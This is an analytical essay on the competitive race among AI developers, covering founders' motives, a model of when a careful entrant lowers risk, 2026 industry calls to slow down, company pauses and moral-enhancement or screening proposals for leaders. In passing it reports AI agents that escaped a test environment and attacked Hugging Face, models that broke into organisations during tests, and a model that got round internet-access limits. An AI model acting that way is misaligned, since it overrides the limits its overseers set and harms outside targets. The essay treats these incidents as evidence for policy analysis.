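Anthropic probably gave up more by delaying. By its own account, it had a first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became the world's best-known AI company. Claude came out the following March. This is good evidence that Anthropic's motives affected what it did, since a company that cared only about revenue would have had strong reason to release first. But the delay did not slow the race for long, because another laboratory was ready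 to release a chatbot. Amodei has said that once the market had changed, Anthropic did many things to stay at the frontier.

Money for safety research has been less secure. In 2024, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping AI under human control, and a team that studied how to prepare for the risks of AGI. Rosie Campbell, who worked on the second team, told the court that the company had shifted its focus from research toward products during her time there, and that it would be difficult to achieve the mission without those teams' work. Ethics Unwrapped reports that nearly half of OpenAI's safety staff left. One of them, Jan Leike, said that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products".

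### Sincere motives under pressure

The founders may have meant what they said and found the incentives too strong. The order of events fits that explanation. In January 2018, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI's "biggest tool" was the moral high ground, and that to keep it they should try their best to remain a non-profit and work harder on safety. He added that they were not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race. He also reported in the email that the people he had spoken to had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. Karpathy warned the same day that investors might push the company in the wrong directions, and fourteen months later OpenAI had investors.

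This reading also predicts that people with especially strong motives would object or leave as the pressure grew, and many did. Campbell, Leike and Sutskever left, although Sutskever still had a stake he valued in court at about $7 billion.

But OpenAI needed so much money from investors because its founders had decided that it must lead. A safety institute or a campaign for regulation could have survived on donations. When OpenAI's lawyer pointed out to Campbell that AI development needs enormous computing power, she agreed that commercial products needed it but said that the mission did not necessarily. The founders' belief that only a front-runner could make a difference therefore helped create the incentives that later overrode their caution.

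### Weaker motives than claimed

The best evidence that the founders' motives were mixed is an email headed "Honest Thoughts" that Sutskever and Brockman sent to Musk and Altman in September 2017, during negotiations over a for-profit company. They told Musk that absolute control seemed extremely important to him, even though he said he didn't want it. They asked Altman why he wanted so much to be chief executive and whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. They also admitted that they hadn't objected sooner to giving one man so much power because they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their own decisions.

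Moral language was also useful to OpenAI's founders. Musk wanted the founding announcement to attract talent and make the public hope that OpenAI would succeed. In 2016, Sutskever defended sharing research partly "for recruitment purposes" while expecting the company to become less open later. Altman said in 2015, perhaps jokingly, that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

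*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) connects the loss of the word "safely" from the statement with the company's restructuring. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) traces the cut to 2024, when OpenAI reduced several sentences to one. OpenAI's founding announcement has also changed. A copy from the day of its release, in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), says AI should be distributed as broadly "as is possible safely", but the version now on OpenAI's website omits "safely". I would not put much weight on these changes. The disbanded teams are better evidence, because a company can delete a word and keep its safety staff, or do the opposite.

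If the founders had been more altruistic, the company's governance might have turned out better. Sutskever and Brockman say as much themselves, admitting that they neglected the question of control while they were thinking about equity. It is much less clear that more altruistic founders would have stayed out of AI. Altman's argument for entering requires only the beliefs that AI was coming anyway and that Google was the wrong company to build it, neither of which is selfish.

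### Whether a careful developer should enter

The founders' defenders can say that entry was right, even if the race got somewhat faster, because a less careful developer would otherwise have led it. This can be true, and a small calculation shows when. Let r be the risk of disaster if the existing leader develops AI without the newcomer, r₁ the leader's risk once the newcomer puts pressure on it, r₂ the newcomer's own risk, and w the newcomer's chance of finishing first. If r₁ is above both r and r₂, entry lowers the overall risk when

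w > (r₁ − r) / (r₁ − r₂).

Suppose that the leader's risk is 20% alone and 25% under pressure. These figures are invented.

| Newcomer's own risk | Chance of winning it needs for entry to reduce the risk |
|---|---|
| 10% | Above 33% |
| 15% | Above 50% |
| 18% | Above 71% |
| 20% or more | Entry never reduces the risk |

A newcomer half as dangerous as the leader needs only a one-in-three chance of winning to justify entering. But if competition wears down its standards until it is as dangerous as the leader would have been alone, entering was a mistake even if it is certain to win. The charter clause, the independent board and the pledge to pause were therefore essential to the case for entering. Whenever one of them weakens, the newcomer's risk, r₂, probably rises, and entering becomes harder to justify.

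The case for a newcomer is much stronger if it makes its rivals safer. OpenAI promised in its Charter to promote the adoption of safety research throughout the field. If such research completely offset the extra pressure, r₁ would be no higher than r, and any newcomer safer than the leader would reduce the risk, however small its chance of winning. Anthropic's supporters could make the same argument about its research. Settling the question would require measuring how much of this research rivals have adopted and how much faster they have had to move.

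In their emails, the founders expressed strong fears about Hassabis's intentions but gave hardly any evidence about his safety practices, so the emails do little to show that Google was the more dangerous developer. Hassabis later signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, as did Altman and Amodei. The founders' trust in one another also broke down. Within two years, Sutskever and Brockman were telling Musk, who had helped found OpenAI to prevent a dictatorship, that its proposed structure could make him the dictator. Then people left to found their own laboratories. Each of the four could be right to think itself safer than Google, but they cannot all be the safest, and every one that joins the race because it believes it is safer adds to the competition the others face.

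## The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement. They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, that AI's capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control it, and that the world might need "the option to buy time". But they said that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody had the technical and governance tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

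Some of the signatories help run these companies. Dario Amodei and four of his co-founders at Anthropic signed, and so did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Wojciech Zaremba, who had turned down a much larger salary to help found OpenAI, also signed, as did Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI complaining that it put products before safety.

The signatories were insiders giving the structural explanation of the race. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". They are well placed to know, but the explanation also suits them, since it excuses anyone who signs and then goes back to work. Signing also required little sacrifice, because they asked a government to prepare for a slowdown and none of them promised one.

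The statement may still have changed what they believed about each other. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, said he signed because it helps establish common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. In the experiment with anonymous three-person teams, students greatly overestimated how many of their teammates would compete. A public list of signatories can correct this kind of mistake, although it leaves out everyone who read the statement and declined to sign.

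### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay

Early in September, the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He accused both companies of rushing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives, according to UA.News' Chinese-language article *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Connor Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, reports in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that Coxon warned AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then echoed the warning.

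NDTV reported that Coxon left before his equity had vested, so his motives are harder to doubt than those of someone who only signed a statement. But Anthropic continued its work without him, and Hubinger, who shared his fear, was still working there. An altruistic researcher with that fear might leave and warn the public, or stay and try to make the systems safer.

On 12 September, Amodei called for the whole AI industry to improve its models more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), he said two developments had convinced him. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by a swarm of OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out long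 tasks by themselves. The agents had broken out of a closed test environment and attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

He proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, would work inside each company with access like an employee's and check whether it kept its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, the only one that did not require it to slow down.

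Sam Altman agreed that companies needed to "pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that this did not endorse any particular policy. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk then added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Holding back releases protects the public from misuse, but it doesn't slow recursive self-improvement, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

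Demis Hassabis also expressed support, Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In July he had proposed a standards body to test the most advanced models across the industry. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips the industry runs on, rejected the idea of a slowdown.

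### What the companies held back

Companies also took action, and the table lists the main things that OpenAI and Anthropic paused or withheld. OpenAI detailed its August pause in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) covers OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's November delay, and *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) covers the shelved release.

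| Made public | Company | What it held back | For how long | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models by trial and reward | Two weeks, and until 28 August for its largest planned run | Its agents attacked Hugging Face |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside tests of its models' hacking abilities, and riskier kinds of training | Several weeks for the training | Its models broke into three organisations during tests |
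| Late September | OpenAI | Training, testing and much of the use of its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards | An internal model got round limits on internet access |
| 28 September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra, due for public release in October | Shelved | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests |
| 30 November | Anthropic | The first and most expensive stage of training its next flagship model | At least six weeks, from November to January | No incident, according to Amodei |

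The companies released few figures on what they gave up. OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% to its computing needs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*), and OpenAI says its September pause had a "real competitive cost". Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees (UA.News, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*). But the company continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up for part of the delay.

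In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier* (Siegler, 2026) compared the industry to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. Siegler admitted the comparison was imperfect because the companies had no formal agreement. Drivers can slow down safely because officials penalise anyone who overtakes, but AI companies had no such protection, and they rarely paused when a competitor did. While OpenAI was holding back some of its training in August, Anthropic saw no need to pause. In September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the incident that led OpenAI to stop training. When Anthropic announced its delay in November, OpenAI proposed common limits within hours but did not respond with a delay of its own.

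The pauses left the market as competitive as before. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197* that by early December customers could subscribe to GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon and Claude Fable 5.2. The autumn releases don't prove that anyone exploited a rival's restraint, because companies had largely built those models before they could know that a competitor would pause.

### What the companies let others see

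The companies responded to each other more readily on openness. Within a day, Altman matched Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's team of six will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

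Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomes this in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but says it falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he adds that no company has fully kept the promise, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect. The first assessments of OpenAI also focus on whether its models behave safely, but a rival deciding whether to slow down needs to know how fast OpenAI is going.

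On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as a measure of that. Perplexity describes how poorly a language model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that always gave the correct continuation a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Pachocki published OpenAI's results as logarithms, and The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reproduces several of them. The right-hand column lists the corresponding perplexities, assuming he used natural logarithms.

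| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| A model that began to solve open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a perplexity level that none of them will cross until they are better at understanding and monitoring what AI systems do. He acknowledges that developers test their models on different texts, and that OpenAI's came from its own internal code. He also acknowledges that a model can become more capable by reasoning at length before answering, without its perplexity falling, so a company could keep to the limit and still pull ahead. No other developer had agreed to the proposal when he published it.

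Publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but Pachocki thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who said it was more than Anthropic had shared. In November, OpenAI gave up some secrecy and Anthropic gave up some time, but neither company had yet matched the other's concession.

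### Washington and Beijing

The employees had addressed their request to the US government. In August the White House was already planning to vet the most advanced models before companies released them widely. But President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, quoted by Alberto, described the essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and exclude the country from global AI governance.

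The suspicion had some basis. Amodei wanted to coordinate with China on safety while keeping American export controls on it. A Chinese official could see a slowdown agreed among democratic countries, combined with restrictions on China, as a plan to preserve an American lead. Amodei himself said that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice that lead.

The two governments did agree to talk. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Such a channel can stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. It provides little assurance that the other side is holding back, because it covers accidents and not the training runs that precede them.

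On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump also vowed that day never to "stifle" AI. Mowshowitz suspects the accord has made it easier for OpenAI to do less, because OpenAI presented its agreements with evaluators as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's more demanding promise.

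In November, Amodei (2026) went beyond voluntary measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing a federal law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit recursive self-improvement and the pace of the most advanced models. He argued that only a law could make everyone comply. Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, but did not specify government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. According to Lotz, the balance of power in Washington was about to shift, and calls for new restrictions on AI were growing.

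### Restraint that depends on the rivals

Martin likens the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI will slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But if that assurance would be enough to make them slow down, they are in a trust dilemma instead.

Amodei's proposals are some evidence that Anthropic is in a trust dilemma. He wants the law to impose an initial waiting period of about 60 to 90 days, during which no company could use a much stronger new model to improve its successors. Anthropic has adopted a waiting period of only 14 days on its own. A company that preferred to race whatever its rivals did would not ask for the longer period. Anthropic could also adopt that period now if it were willing to hold back regardless of its rivals. Its behaviour is what one would expect from a company that wants to slow down but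 is afraid of being left behind.

OpenAI complains of the same problem. In a November statement summarised in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company said that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories followed comparable standards. Competition law adds to the difficulty, because a court might treat an agreement to slow down as a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Banks and Schiff had backed a bill in July to exempt AI laboratories from competition law when they share information about threats. That exemption would not cover an agreement about speed.

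Two facts fit less well. Asking for a strict law carries little risk if Congress is unlikely to pass it. Anthropic also delayed its training in November without any assurance, although in February it had dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Altruism could explain the delay, since a more altruistic player in a trust dilemma needs less confidence in its rival before it cooperates. Anthropic may also have had little to lose from a six-week delay during which smaller experiments continued.

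### What the companies stood to gain

Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public when their leaders called for restraint. Anthropic listed on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion. Amodei announced the delay eleven days later, and Anthropic's share price rose 16% that day. A slowdown could appeal to investors because training is so expensive. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, but only 27% of that went on serving paying customers, according to *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), a Hungarian article in Világgazdaság. The remaining $6.5 billion or so covered training, research and free users, among other things. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that investors can more easily see how a laboratory will make a profit if it isn't spending billions on an endless race.

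But the share price is weak evidence, because on the same day a broker recommended the shares and a major index added them. AI shares fell in September, when Amodei, Altman and Musk first called for a slowdown. Altman also said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's listing, though the company was expected to spend $45 billion more than it took in that year. Someone using talk of safety to sell shares would probably not postpone the sale, unless he had other reasons to wait and cited safety because it sounded more respectable.

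Albergotti's argument also doesn't explain why, if slowing down saves so much money, selfish companies didn't do it years ago. They didn't because a company that slows down alone saves on training but loses customers to better models. Only a joint slowdown is clearly profitable. A profit-seeking company would therefore want a limit that binds its competitors, just as a frightened one would.

Critics suspect that the limits would bind small competitors most. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to get rules that would favour it. In October 2026, a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress leaked. One of the company's main lobbyists then promised to revise the part of the draft about whether federal rules would override state laws. In November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, and that states should be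 free to go further in most areas. He also wants the new rules to apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but leaves it to regulators to decide where that begins. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the critics' theory, because companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, whereas the debate about AI is widely watched.

### Whether the evidence changed their minds

Amodei says he changed his position because the facts changed. He thinks the pause proposed in 2023 "made little sense" because the models of the time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks in any significant way, so researchers would have had little to study. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks an extra year or two would be very valuable now because researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what can go wrong.

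If this is right, Anthropic didn't need better people to slow down. In February it weakened its promise to pause, and in November it delayed its most important training run. The same man was in charge both times, and nothing suggests that he became more altruistic in between. The attack on Hugging Face and the acceleration that worried him both happened between the two decisions. Altman's position moved in the same direction, and he said in November that wanting limits on superintelligence was "not a natural position for me".

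In Tan's model, fear of a catastrophe was not enough to slow the race, and it sped up players who thought themselves safer than their rivals. Amodei concluded that AI was more dangerous than he had thought, but he also warned companies against dismissing the attack as one developer's failure. He wrote that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, and that every company should act as if the attack had happened to it. This shift away from believing one's own company is safer can remove the saviour premium.

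Amodei still applies the premium to other countries. He rejects a complete pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Mowshowitz thinks Amodei overestimates this danger, since the United States is well ahead and has other ways to slow China down. If Mowshowitz is right, better information about China could slow American companies further even if no one became more altruistic.

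Both the evidence and Anthropic's position in the race changed between 2023 and 2026. In 2023 Anthropic was trying to catch up with OpenAI, and a pause would have been awkward to ask for. By the autumn of 2026, it was one of two companies that Alberto thinks dominate the frontier. In the 2013 race model, the leader can take more safety precautions without losing its lead when it is further ahead, so Anthropic's improved position might explain its new caution just as well as the new evidence does. The self-serving bias could also have led Amodei to find the case for a pause weak when a pause would have hurt his company most.

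He also asked what anyone would have done with the extra time in 2023. In July 2026, he signed a statement that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to pace AI. Governments and companies could have spent those three years developing the tools, and they would not have needed more capable models to study.

A weaker version of the moral explanation still holds. Someone who cares about more of the people who would die has more to lose from doom, so they would need less evidence of danger to accept an agreement not to build. More altruistic leaders might have wanted an agreement in 2023, when the danger was less certain, but they would still have had to persuade their rivals.

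### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

The incidents of 2026 came with new evidence, bad publicity and preparations for share listings all at once, so the effects of each are hard to separate. What a company restricts out of sight of customers and reporters helps show its motives. A company mainly protecting its reputation would delay releases but keep using its best models internally. One trying to save money would train less but use the models it had already paid for as much as possible. Only a company worried about recursive self-improvement or losing control would have a strong reason to limit its own use of its models. OpenAI did so in September, and Anthropic's 14-day rule does too. These limits are the best signs so far that some of the fear is real, though outsiders have only the companies' word for how strictly they apply them.

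Anthropic's behaviour in January will be another test of the commercial explanation. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety. If he does so while OpenAI trains a stronger model and Anthropic's share price falls, that explanation will look much weaker. If training starts on schedule, outsiders will learn little unless the embedded evaluators can say whether the company met its own standard.

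Testing whether assurance is what has been missing would require providing it. If evaluators could confirm to each company that the others were keeping to a common limit, companies that sincerely wanted to slow down should accept longer waiting periods, closer to the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. If they found new reasons to refuse, their earlier appeals to competitive pressure would look like an excuse. Their responses to a bill with real penalties would also help show whether they were sincere, especially what their lobbyists said about it in private.

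A serious incident that got little public attention would reveal the most about companies' beliefs. Suppose one company's evaluators found dangerous behaviour and told the other laboratories confidentially. A company that then slowed down would be responding to the evidence, because it would have no public embarrassment to avoid or investors to impress.

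## Proposals to select or change the people who decide

Only a few people decide how fast companies build the most advanced AI. They include the six company heads who signed the White House accord in September 2026 and the American and Chinese presidents. Persson and Savulescu wanted to improve humanity as a whole, but improving these eight people, or choosing others for their jobs, might be enough to slow the AI race.

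### Moral enhancement for leaders

Bioethicists have written very little about enhancing leaders, and almost nothing about enhancing the people who build AI. Specker and colleagues sorted the arguments about biomedical moral enhancement into six groups, none of which was about people in power. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, quotes a writer who would make such enhancement mandatory for police officers and politicians. He argues that the public already expects more of them than of other people, that they often fall short, and that many evils come from the orders of political leaders. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog suggests that politicians should take psychedelics if these prove to be safe and effective moral enhancers.

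The closest proposal for AI developers comes from the Australian computational scientist James Harland, who, according to another BioEdge report, wants machine-learning researchers to have formal training in moral philosophy. But that report is about how machines such as self-driving cars should handle moral dilemmas, not how fast companies should build them.

Nobody yet has a treatment to give these leaders. Kudlek (2022), in *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement*, found no consensus on any relevant aspect, including what an enhancement should do. Even a treatment that worked would need leaders willing to take it. Gibson (2020), in *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*, notes that Persson and Savulescu first wanted compulsory enhancement, because the people who most need it are the least likely to volunteer, but have since moved away from that position. A president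 would be especially hard to compel, because presidents command many of the officials who would have to enforce the treatment. *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* adds that enhanced people might claim a larger share of political power, and that even a bogus treatment could help authoritarians rule.

### Screening out malevolent candidates

Refusing someone a job requires no medical breakthrough. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, want to keep malevolent people out of the most powerful positions, such as head of government or chief executive. By malevolent they mean people with highly elevated levels of at least some of the four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad:

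- Machiavellianism: manipulating and deceiving others for one's own ends, with indifference to morality.
- Narcissism: an inflated sense of one's own importance and a need for admiration.
- Psychopathy: callousness, boldness and impulsiveness, without guilt or empathy.
- Sadism: taking pleasure in other people's suffering.

The traits tend to occur together, and people who have them tend to be less altruistic, humble and honest. Mild forms are common, but Althaus and Baumann focus on extreme cases, in which they include Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They expect such a person in charge of an AI project to ignore warning signs, skip precautions and make threats more readily than others would. They cite a study that found American presidents who scored higher for altruism were less likely to use military force. But they say there is only fairly weak evidence that malevolent leaders increase broader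 dangers, such as arms races. Historians may also notice cruelty more readily in a leader who did great harm.

The main difficulty is finding a test that works. Psychologists mostly use interviews and questionnaires, and a clever candidate can lie in both. A standard 20-item checklist for psychopathy counts impulsiveness as well as callousness, although a callous person with good self-control is probably more dangerous than an impulsive one. *Reimagining malevolence* similarly criticises current tests for picking out the most visibly harmful people, who are not necessarily the most harmful. *What is malevolence?* points out that dark traits are compatible with moral convictions, so a candidate's sincere devotion to a cause such as AI safety would not rule out such traits.

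Investigators could question former colleagues, but a charming candidate may have fooled or bribed them. Brain scans might be harder to cheat, but researchers would need to study psychopaths to develop such a test. The psychopaths they can study are mostly those already diagnosed, who may differ from those who escape notice.

Even an imperfect test could be useful. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 of 1,000 candidates are malevolent, and that a test catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the others. The test flags 18 malevolent people and 98 others. Since about five in six of those flagged are not malevolent, the result would be a terrible basis for publicly calling anyone a psychopath. But only 2 of the 884 candidates who pass are malevolent, or 0.2% instead of 2%. If malevolent candidates learn to cheat and the test catches only 45% of them, the share among those who pass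 is 1.2%.

Althaus and Baumann compare such screening to a top-secret security clearance, for which officials interview a candidate's former spouses, friends and neighbours, read psychiatric records and sometimes use a polygraph. Most employers could not justify this, but people accept it when the stakes are high enough. The head of a leading AI laboratory might reasonably face something similar. But a government could misuse the test to brand its opponents as psychopaths.

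Other proposals in the essay do not require a test. Althaus and Baumann suggest having more women as leaders, because dark traits are more common among men. They also think stable democracies choose more trustworthy leaders than other systems do. They discuss selecting embryos against dark traits, but this would come far too late for the present race. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours says in its profile *Risks from malevolent actors* that work on the problem could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but that it knows of fewer high-impact opportunities there than in its top priority areas.

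### One exception can be enough

Suppose five people decide independently whether to hold back, and each has a 10% chance of defecting. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one defects is 41%. The table also gives the result for eight people, the size of the group described at the start of this section.

| Chance that each defects | At least one of five defects | At least one of eight defects |
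|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 57% |
| 5% | 23% | 34% |
| 2% | 10% | 15% |
| 1% | 5% | 8% |

In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), the philosopher John Harris objects that enhancing everybody would still leave exceptions. He notes that Persson and Savulescu consider the danger unacceptable if even a very few people are malevolent enough to use weapons of mass destruction. Yet an enhancement that reached every person on Earth would only reduce malevolence, not eliminate it. By that standard, the scheme fails if one person escapes its effects. Harris also repeats the astronomer Martin Rees's remark that a global village will have its global village idiots, and adds that incompetent people can cause disasters too.

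Persson and Savulescu reply that they never claimed moral enhancement would be sufficient. They think it is necessary and would improve humanity's chances of controlling its most destructive technology. This seems right to me as far as it goes. In the table, halving each person's chance of defecting from 10% to 5% cuts the overall chance from 41% to 23%, which would be well worth having if a defection could lead to a catastrophe. But all five people's chances would have to fall to about 2% each to bring the overall chance down to 10%.

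Gibson argues that enhancement could work without reaching everyone, much as vaccination protects some unvaccinated people. People copy each other's behaviour, and Gibson cites a study of organisations in which rudeness could spread to people who had never met the person who started it. If enough people had the treatment, the rest would see fewer bad examples and more good ones. Gibson admits that this would not directly stop a small group bent on destruction, and leaves such groups to the police and other institutions.

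Imitation matters in the AI race as well. In the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players chose Unsafe more often after their rival had done so. The 41% assumes independent decisions, so it is only a rough guide. If five developers always made the same choice, the chance that at least one defected would be 10% instead of 41%, but if one did, all five would race.

Harris's objection is also stronger for weapons than for AI development. Anyone with a lethal virus can release it, but a developer that is years behind can cut corners without much effect on others, unless the leaders believe it is catching up. Improving the people at a few leading laboratories would therefore address much of the danger, as long as only a few laboratories are close to the front.

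### Honest mistakes by well-meaning people

If each of five people has a 10% chance of defecting, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41%, whatever their reasons for defecting. They may be selfish one time in ten, or they may be perfectly altruistic and make an honest mistake one time in ten.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse the case of honest mistakes. Each of N people can take a step alone that affects everyone. All of them want only what is best for everyone, but none knows the step's true value, V. Each person's estimate is V plus a random error, and anyone whose estimate is above zero goes ahead. If V is negative, the chance that at least one person takes the harmful step is

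1 − F(−V)ᴺ,

where F(x) is the probability that an error is no greater than x.

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A step with a true value of −1.28 then looks beneficial to any one person 10% of the time, and at least one of five people takes it 41% of the time. This happens even though estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone. Similarly, the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since all the other bidders thought the item was worth less (Armstrong, 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*).

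Bostrom and colleagues give the physicist Joseph Rotblat as a possible example. In 1939 he realised that a chain reaction in uranium could cause an enormous explosion, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. He made neither decision out of greed, and a kinder man with the same beliefs might have done the same.

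Improving people's judgement reduces their errors, unlike increasing their altruism. If the standard deviation of the errors fell by half, the chance that one of the five would take the harmful step would fall from 41% to under 3%. This supports Harris, who prefers education and improvements in general thinking to treatments aimed at moral feelings.

The curse can also block good agreements. Suppose a treaty would benefit the world but takes effect only if all five governments involved ratify it, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmful. The treaty has a 41% chance of failing, even though every government means well. A plan to slow AI that needs every developer's consent has the same weakness.

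Bostrom and colleagues propose remedies that reduce the effect of mistakes without requiring anyone to become kinder. The simplest is for people to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. But some evidence is dangerous to share, and people may still disagree even after seeing all of it.

People who cannot talk to each other can set a higher threshold for acting. Each estimates the step's value on the assumption that everyone else has decided against it, and goes ahead only if it still seems worthwhile. In one example, the best rule for two people is to act only on an estimate above 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1. If the five people in the earlier example used a threshold of 1, the chance of a harmful step would fall from 41% to under 6%. A step with a true value of +1.28 would still go ahead 99% of the time, because only one of the five has to approve it.

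People can also defer to a law, a custom or a vote while still thinking the group is wrong. If five voters each have an independent 10% chance of error, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. In 1974, American biologists deferred to a group decision to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. They agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following February.

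A vote on AI would require deciding who can take part. If only the developers able to build a dangerous system could vote, the voters would be unusually optimistic, because people who thought the system too dangerous would never have acquired the ability to build it. Bostrom and colleagues mention this bias, and the argument that everyone affected should have a say. They also doubt whether a country should have a vote if it intends to go ahead whatever the result. National laws alone would not be enough, since the most optimistic country could still build the system first.

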